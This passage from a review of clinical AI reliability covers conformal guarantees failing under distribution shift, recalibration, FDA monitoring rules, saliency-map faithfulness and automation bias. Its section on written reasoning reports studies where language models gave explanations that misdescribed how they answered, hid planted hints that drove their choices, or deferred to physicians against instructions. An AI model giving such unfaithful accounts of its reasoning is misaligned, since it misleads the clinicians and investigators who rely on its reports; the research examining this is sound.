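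A guarantee can also hold overall while failing the patients who most need review. Li and colleagues applied two existing models to 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. Their triage rule released a patient without human review if the conformal set contained only "survives". With the model that used clinical data, the rule at first sent everyone to review. After the researchers corrected the model's probabilities for the lower death rate in this group, only 42.5% needed review. Overall coverage, the share of sets containing the true outcome, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the rule now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. With the other model, which used scan features, it released 41% of them with or without the correction. These figures are averages over 200 random divisions of the same patients, with about 14 deaths in each test group, so the exact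 percentages are uncertain.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a far larger dataset of 106,488 intensive-care patients at 82 American hospitals. The researchers predicted deaths, using separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, so the 90% guarantee nearly held at the new hospitals. Among patients who died, however, coverage was only 16.1%. Because fewer than 11% of patients died, overall coverage could stay near 90% even though the sets missed most deaths. When the researchers multiplied the predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6% throughout, so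 a hospital that tracked only that number would not have detected these changes.

Error limits for software that outlines organs on CT scans also failed on scans from a different source. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs so that a program would miss no more than 10% of the organ's volume on average. The limits held on new scans from the original collection. On 163 scans of cancer and surgical patients from another collection, the program exceeded the limit for seven of the 12 organs. The missed share of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit were the adrenal glands, whose thresholds of zero made the program mark everything as gland. Surgery doesn't seem to explain the failures,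 because the average miss rate was nearly the same in patients with and without organs removed. Differences between scanners might, but the data did not include enough scanner detail to test this.

It is also hard to predict which models a change will damage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, though on eight supply-chain tasks rather than medical ones. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, but the size of that change was almost unrelated to how much coverage fell.

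The loss of coverage was more closely related to how heavily a model relied on its single most important input (a correlation of 0.83). But one model that relied heavily on a single input lost almost no coverage, and the relationship was much weaker for neural networks. A hospital that detects a change in its patients therefore still has to check whether the model's errors have increased.

### Clinicians in unfamiliar settings

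Doctors also become less accurate outside the settings and specialties they know. A doctor who moves from a specialist hospital to a general practice may keep suspecting diseases that are rare there. The non-specialists in Frey and colleagues' study often misdiagnosed hormone disorders.

A doctor may notice that a case is unfamiliar and ask for help. For example, a doctor assessing someone for kidney disease would see that there was no urine test and could order one. Eniolade's models received a typical value for the missing test and produced a prediction as usual.

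The evidence that doctors notice reliably is mixed. Their doubts were informative in the Swiss emergency department, but their confidence was not in Frey and colleagues' study. Neither study followed doctors from one setting to another, so both are indirect evidence. Developers can also add a check to a model for unusual inputs, though Lee's results suggest that such a check may be of little use for predicting how many errors will follow.

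### Repairs and what they cost

#### Correcting for prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a clinic can correct each probability with

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

A fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.08, so a 50% risk becomes 7.5%. This adjustment works only if the clinic knows the new prevalence and if ill and healthy patients each have the same mix of findings as before.

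Li and colleagues used a correction of this form, and it led their triage rule to release patients who later died. The correction made the probabilities fit the new group better on average, but the rule still applied one conformal threshold to everyone, and survivors largely determined that threshold. Setting separate thresholds for deaths and survivors cut the share of dying patients released from 39% to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. A typical calibration group of 31 patients had seven deaths, but a 90% target needs at least nine, so the method usually had to include "dies" in every prediction set and could release nobody. A hospital with the same death rate would need 55 patients with known outcomes to have a 90% chance of at least nine deaths among them.

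More data doesn't remove the trade-off between covering deaths and predicting a single outcome. When You et al. calibrated separately by outcome and predicted risk, the prediction sets included "dies" for 90.8% of the patients who died, but 63.7% of all patients received a set containing both "dies" and "survives".

#### Reweighting

When the mix of patients has changed, a clinic can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble its new ones. Each calibration patient gets the weight

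w(x) = frequency of findings x in the new population / frequency in the old one.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that conformal guarantees hold with these weights if the weights are correct and the link between findings and disease has not changed. Adhikary and colleagues did not rely on this method because they could not assume that the link between scans and organ outlines had stayed the same.

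Reweighting also reduces the amount of useful data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration patients are over 80, but half of the new hospital's patients are. Each older patient then counts five times and each younger one about 0.56 times. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 360 would without weights. If the calibration group had no patients over 80, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

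#### Adaptive thresholds

Instead of estimating what has changed, a clinic can adjust the threshold after each result. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It updates the working error rate, α_t, after each patient:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss).

Here α is the target error rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the last set omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run error rate stays near 10% no matter how the patients change.

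The method needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. If Li and colleagues' patients had to be followed for two years, the threshold would always be two years out of date. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so a run of errors in one month can be offset by overly large sets in the next. Lee found that the method restored overall coverage in the supply-chain tasks but made the sets much less informative.

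#### Local recalibration

A hospital can avoid most assumptions about what has changed by using data from its own recent patients to set new thresholds. It needs confirmed diagnoses or expert labels for those patients, and it still has to assume that its next patients will resemble them.

For six of the 12 organs on CT, including the liver and both kidneys, Adhikary and colleagues needed 25 labelled local scans to restore the 10% limit while keeping the outlines usable. They counted an outline as usable if at least half the marked volume belonged to the organ. The pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands did not reach that standard even with 100. These numbers are probably optimistic, because the calibration and test scans came from the same site.

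A weaker guarantee, which limits only the average over all possible calibration groups, needed 10 to 15 scans for the first six organs. But for some organs, the program then missed more than 10% of the volume on up to 17.4% of scans, compared with at most 1% under the stricter method with 25 calibration scans.

### Monitoring after deployment

All these repairs depend on someone noticing a change. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for advice on how to detect such changes. The FDA lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure as possible causes of declining performance, and notes that tests on past cases are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

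The most direct approach is to keep counting errors, but outcomes can take months or years to appear. Errors are harder to count among patients the model clears, because they may never have the test that would reveal a mistake. In the earlier example of a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, suppose only flagged patients have biopsies. Of 1,000 patients, the model flags 116, and biopsies confirm disease in 18. If a new scanner lowers the sensitivity to 60%, the model will flag 110 patients, and biopsies will confirm disease in 12. The clinic would see almost the same numbers if the model worked as well as before but the prevalence had fallen to 1.3%. It can't tell from its biopsies whether the disease has become rarer or the model is missing four times as many ill patients.

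Testing a random sample of cleared patients would show whether the model still worked, but the sample would have to be large. Among 300 cleared patients, the clinic would find an average of 0.7 missed cases if the model still worked and 2.7 if its sensitivity had fallen to 60%. Chance could easily hide that difference. Follow-up tests can also be expensive or harmful, and a hospital that adopted the model to avoid unnecessary biopsies may be reluctant to biopsy patients the model has cleared.

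Treatment can distort the counts too. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the records may show the alert as a false alarm.

Pooling results across hospitals gives a larger sample but can hide failures at individual hospitals. For example, coverage of 80% at one hospital and 100% at another averages 90%. You et al. found this kind of cancellation when they calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. For logistic regression, separate calibration brought coverage in these groups 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled the hospitals, but only about half a point closer when they assessed each hospital on its own.

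### What regulators ask for

As of early December 2026, the FDA has published detailed advice about the performance of AI-enabled devices over time, but much of it is still in draft or under discussion. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which is not binding, recommends that makers test a device at several sites, and suggests that at least three in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. It also asks for results by patient subgroup and an account of any differences between the tested version and the released one. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that makers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical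 robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the software changes it expects to make. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes consistent with the plan don't need a further application if the device remains safe and effective. In August 2025 the FDA issued final, nonbinding recommendations on what these plans should contain for AI. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to specify how they will test and monitor each change, and then to make the change exactly as planned. Such a plan can cover a maker's own updates, but a supplier's change to an underlying language model can be harder to anticipate.

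The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, addresses this problem but sets no requirements. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own model. Other ideas in the FDA paper include repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, even though earlier guidance allowed it. The trade would make patients' safety depend more on monitoring, which may not detect missed diagnoses.

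The EU's medical device regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime, but it does not prescribe a method for detecting when a machine-learning model's performance declines.

American hospitals still lack a consistent way to check the AI they use. On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to build a public monitoring tool. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and use 12 months of their performance data. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who may take a device offline.

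## Explaining why an error happened

Counting errors can show a hospital that a model is failing, but not why. One case in Lewis and colleagues' pilot study of calcium deposits shows how hard it is to find out why. The woman had cancer, which 62.9% of the human readers recognised, but the AI model gave her mammogram a score of 0.087, well below the cut-off of 0.2. On one view of the breast, the model's saliency map, a heat map of the regions that contributed to its score, highlighted an area that overlapped the tumour.

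The map makes it more likely that the tumour affected the model's calculations, but it doesn't explain the low score. An investigator might want to know which parts of the image drove the score, what flaw in the data or training made the model respond that way, or whether the model will miss the next cancer like this one, but no single tool is enough to answer all three questions.

| Tool | What drove this output? | What flaw in data or training caused the failure? | Will it recur? |
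|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map or feature attribution | Partly, if it passes tests | May suggest a suspect | No |
| Interpretable model | Yes | May suggest a suspect | Shows who will get the same output, but not how often it will be wrong |
| Written reasoning of a language model | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Retraining without the suspected flaw | No | Yes, if the failure disappears | Only with further tests |
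| Testing on similar new cases | No | No | Yes, as a rate |

If the developers suspect that the training data contained too few cancers of this kind, they could add some, retrain the model and see whether it now detects others like them. They would need to train several copies with the added cancers and several without, because copies that differ only in their random starting values can disagree about the same patient. To find out how often the failure recurs, they would need to test the model on similar cancers it had never processed. If it missed three of 30, the true miss rate would probably be between 2% and 27%.

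### Saliency maps

Several methods produce saliency maps. Occlusion blurs a small window of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the whole breast. Grad-CAM works out which patterns in the network's last image-processing layer most affect the score, and marks where they occur. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a black image into the mammogram and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way.

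In the pilot study's model, by contrast, the map is a step in the calculation. The model uses it to select three patches of the image for closer analysis, then combines the results with its analysis of the whole image. A patch containing the tumour could therefore stand out on the map and still contribute little to the final score.

A saliency map is faithful if it marks what influenced the model, and merely plausible if it marks what a doctor would expect. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested both properties on 1,345 scanned film mammograms of breasts with cancer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the tumour in 58% of images of less dense breasts and 44% of images of dense ones. Much of the gap arose because cancers in the dense breasts more often appeared as calcium deposits, which the maps located less well. After adjustment for such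 differences, the gap was about eight percentage points and could have been due to chance.

To test faithfulness, Jaheen erased the most highlighted pixels, then the least highlighted ones, and compared how far the score fell. Erasing the most highlighted pixels had the larger effect in 94% to 99% of images, so the maps contained information about the networks. Jaheen also erased the tumours themselves and found that the networks relied on them less in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed a tumour may therefore have been faithful, because the network was barely using the tumour.

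The result of such a test depends on how the researchers erase parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast MRI scans, starting with those the map highlighted most, and tracked the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. When they painted the patches black, average confidence was 0.346 with the best map and 0.355 when they removed patches in random order, so the map looked almost worthless. When they made the network skip the patches instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares resemble nothing in a normal scan, so they probably disrupt the network wherever they are. The network was right about only 57% of the test scans, and the best maps for a stronger network might be different.

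### Feature attributions

Feature attributions divide a model's output among its inputs, such as age and blood results. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, borrows its rule from game theory. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of serious infection for a typical patient, 20% for one with a fever, 30% for one with a high white cell count, and 60% for one with both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. SHAP averages these and credits fever with 20 points. By the same calculation, the white cell count gets 30. In general,

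sum of the attributions = output for this patient − output for the typical patient.

In this example, 20 + 30 = 60 − 10. Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results.

An attribution can add up correctly without being faithful, since 45 and 5 also add up to 50. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two further tests. One removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how far the prediction falls, and the other keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the prediction remains. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied such tests to a small language model, using texts that included descriptions of emergency patients. LIME and two versions of SHAP identified influential words better than random selection did. For the emergency patients,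 the top-ranked words alone produced a higher predicted probability than the full description, apparently because the remaining text made the model less certain.

Attributions are less dependable when inputs are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of attributions on a scale where random ones scored about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality, which used 11 correlated chemical measurements. Many blood tests are correlated too, so the same problem could arise in medicine.

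Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only the model's prediction. For Caruana's pneumonia network, it might have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but not that asthma patients in the data died less often because they received intensive care.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up points. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues distinguishing this from "explainable" AI, which fits a readable approximation to an opaque model while the opaque model makes the decisions. The approximation can misrepresent the opaque model, but an interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

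Readable rules revealed the asthma problem in the pneumonia data, but readability doesn't prevent failures. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, was one of the five kidney-disease models whose guarantees failed on the Boston patients. Someone who thought to check its weights could have seen how much it relied on the missing urine tests.

Simple models may also be less accurate, especially on images, where a single pixel has no medical meaning. Researchers have trained language models with far fewer internal connections to make their calculations easier to trace, but these models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size.

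### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used this technique. Fourteen of them depended on the written steps being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

That assumption can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. In a study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one.

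#### Removing the evidence

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. When the researchers blanked out these passages one at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They take this as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts that the models justify afterwards.

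The test can't establish that, because the difference between correct and incorrect answers could arise even if the reasoning were equally faithful in both. A patient with crushing chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised troponin level is probably having a heart attack, and a doctor who relied on all three findings might well make the same diagnosis from any two. But an uncertain model may change its answer after almost any edit, and uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong.

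#### Changing the question or the reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by shortening, deleting or altering parts of their written reasoning and then having them continue to an answer. For 11 of the models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. But the models still had the question and could have solved it from scratch.

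The researchers also changed important details in the questions. For example, they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer. Among the 11 models whose reasoning they could analyse, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians checked a sample of the edited questions and found none where they both thought the correct answer had clearly changed, so keeping the answer was usually defensible, though it is harder to defend reasoning that ignored the change.

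Xu and colleagues call a model's written reasoning decorative if it doesn't drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive it. Their evidence supports the term "decorative", but it comes from multiple-choice questions and mostly from small, older models. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that on harder problems a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, and those steps would then be more informative.

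#### Planting a hint

The most direct way to test a model's explanation of an error is to plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. In their written reasoning, Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Anyone relying on that reasoning to investigate the errors would often have missed the cause.

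Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. When they allowed models to write more, the models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps didn't mention it. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning, but such reasoning is little help to an investigator if it leaves out the cause of the error.

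*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give complete and correct reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Reviewers can't detect this by marking the reasoning against a checklist. Testing for it requires changing something and watching the result, and nobody has yet built such a test into the evaluation of free-text answers about patients followed over time.

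### How clinicians explain their errors

Doctors can answer questions about a mistake and may mention things no record contains, such as an interruption or worry about another patient. But people also construct reasons afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, yet none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result for older language models, which favoured an answer because of its position in the list, but their explanations never mentioned this. Afolabi and colleagues found almost no such effect in newer models.

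Barez and colleagues still want a stricter standard for models than for people. They argue that investigators can check a person's account against documents, whereas training can teach a model to hide its real reasons. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal calculations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. They can also run a model again with one finding removed, which they can't do with a doctor, who would remember the patient.

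Recording doctors' reasoning while they work, as in the study of hormone disorders, avoids some of the distortion of hindsight. Investigators can also compare this reasoning with the computer record, which would show, for example, whether a doctor had opened the test results before making a diagnosis.

After a serious error, a hospital may hold a case review, in which colleagues go through the notes and discuss what went wrong. In a root-cause analysis, which is more systematic, a team interviews the staff, reconstructs the sequence of events, and asks at each point what allowed the error to continue. These methods can reveal that nobody read a result, that a handover was poor, or that a test wasn't available. In the Swiss case of necrotising fasciitis, for instance, a team might ask why an iodine allergy left the doctors without a quick way to rule out a clot in the lungs.

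The main weakness of these reviews is that the reviewers usually know the outcome, so warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. Reviewers also disagree, as the Swiss internists did. Reviewers often find several contributing factors for one error, and a list of factors doesn't show which, if removed, would have prevented it. A hospital that changes its procedures after a review can learn whether the change worked only by counting later errors.

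### Scorzato's argument

Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that estimating a model's error depends on understanding the model. If this is right, a hospital that gives up on unreliable explanations can't avoid the need to understand the model by measuring how often it is wrong.

A familiar point in the philosophy of science is that infinitely many models fit any set of data, and these models can make different predictions about the next case. Choosing between them requires assumptions that can't be derived from the data, such as that future patients will resemble past ones. Every error estimate depends on such assumptions. More testing doesn't remove them. Newton's laws, for example, passed every test for two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

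Scorzato then compares how complex the assumptions are. Complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest statement, in measurable quantities, of everything needed to reproduce a model's predictions. A physical theory needs a few equations and some constants, many of which other fields have tested independently. For a neural network, nobody knows which details of training matter, so the statement may have to include the training data and billions of starting values. The disagreements among copies of the same medical image model support this concern.

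This complexity matters because estimating a prediction's uncertainty involves comparing the model with reasonable alternatives. Scientists largely agree on the serious alternatives to an established theory, but a large network has so many variants that nobody can say which ones to include, so the uncertainty estimate is itself uncertain. Scorzato therefore treats interpretability as a precondition for plausibly assessing reliability. Scorzato uses the term to mean that people can review the assumptions, not that they can follow every calculation, which is also impossible for most modern physics.

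Machine learning differs from ordinary science in degree here. Scorzato says that machine-learning models and traditional scientific models both go wrong through bad measurements, wrong assumptions about the phenomenon and badly fitted parameters, and that the differences are quantitative. Logistic regression falls between a physical theory and a neural network, which also suggests a continuum.

HLRS's *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a review from a computing centre in Stuttgart, agrees that machine learning isn't alone in relying on assumptions. It criticises Scorzato for ignoring cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest, but adds that this method's own assumptions often fail. It also finds Scorzato's definition of "measurable" close to circular. Scorzato's argument that networks are irreducibly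 complex depends on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer, and the definition excludes any quantity that behaves this way.

Scorzato's conclusion is too strong for the simplest kind of estimate. As in the reply to Symons and Horner, a hospital that tests a fixed model on randomly chosen patients can bound the model's average error, however complex the model is. Complexity matters when the hospital wants to apply that estimate to different patients. Doctors can check whether each item in a short score still means the same thing for those patients, but they often don't know what to check in a neural network.

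### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London argues that careful testing of results can be a better guide than an explanation. On this view, insisting on explainable models even when they are less accurate could harm patients.

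Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a model helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output. A slightly less accurate model they interpret correctly may do more good than a more accurate one they misunderstand or refuse to use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand an opaque model and justify their decisions.

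London's comparison with drugs is strongest when researchers have tested a model as they would test a drug, by measuring what happens to patients. Many tests check only whether the model's answers match the labels. Caruana's pneumonia network did well on such a test despite the danger it posed to patients with asthma. A trial might have revealed the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it, whereas the readable rules exposed the problem beforehand.

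The comparison also has little relevance to repairing a model. If a patient does not respond to lithium, a psychiatrist can try another drug without knowing why lithium failed, but a developer who wants a model to stop missing a certain kind of tumour needs at least a good guess about what to change.

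## What error remains after a clinician or a second model checks the output

Hospitals can't count on an explanation to expose a model's mistakes, so they usually have a clinician check its output. Developers increasingly use a second model as a checker too. The error that remains depends on how many wrong answers the checker corrects and how many right answers the checker spoils. If the model is wrong for a share e of patients, and the checker corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones,

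remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

A doctor's check can add more errors than it removes if the model is already accurate. Suppose that a model misdiagnoses 10% of patients, and that a doctor corrects 60% of those mistakes but changes 2% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones. The model's uncorrected mistakes affect 4% of patients and the doctor's new ones affect 1.8%, so the error rate falls to 5.8%. If the model misdiagnosed only 2% of patients, the same doctor would raise the error rate to about 2.8%, by correcting the diagnosis for 1.2% of patients and spoiling it for about 2%.

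A doctor can correct a mistake only if they notice it and can still judge the case independently. The joint-error formula can describe a doctor and a model that work separately, but a doctor who has read the model's answer is no longer working separately. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

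### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of combining clinicians and AI comes from the Swedish breast screening trial, known as MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues report these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

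| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or higher | 38 | 48 |

The main test was for non-inferiority, meaning whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end is just below 1.20. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

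The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found only after the two-year follow-up, in which case finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may have put more cancers in the AI group to begin with.

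MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it doesn't show how the AI would perform alone or whether the sorting or the marks helped more. The workflow also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. This would help a screening programme short of radiologists even if AI did not improve detection, as long as the number of missed cancers stayed similar.

### When the advice is wrong

MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong AI output. To find out what clinicians do when the output is wrong, researchers usually plant errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half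 of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis. Only half of the cases had flawed advice, so if those cases account for the whole 18.3-point difference, accuracy on them was about 37 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

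These losses are evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice, which even a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would have missed. Training did not protect physicians from wrong advice in this trial, but the trial can't show whether AI that is usually right would make them perform worse overall.

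Experienced specialists are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
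|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The scale has several categories, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer. Even so, the very experienced radiologists gave more wrong ratings than correct ones after a wrong suggestion.

Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary practice, though the evidence is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught its mistakes.

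### When clinicians ignore correct advice

Clinicians also overrule models that are right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. When they changed their answers after seeing the AI's output, 9% of the changes were from right to wrong, even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it.

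*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model had a higher AUC than 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The physicians in the NOHARM study similarly left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

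Urging doctors to trust AI less would reduce automation bias but make this opposite mistake more common. Doctors would do better with a way to tell which answers to trust. In the study Rajpurkar described, AI worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the cases on which it is confident, as in deferral, and showing its opinion on the remaining cases only to clinicians who are unsure.

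### Who answers first

If a doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, the model can't influence that diagnosis, but the diagnosis may influence the model's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician answer first with having the model answer first, using 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. After the physician and the model had each assessed a case, the model produced a table comparing and criticising their diagnoses.

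Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% using ordinary resources and 82% after consulting the model, though part of this improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, and the model alone scored about 87%.

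In this trial, the model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second than when it answered first. It also repeated all of the physician's recommended next steps in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers had told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's, but the instruction evidently didn't work. Software that withholds the physician's answer until the model has given its own would be a more reliable safeguard.

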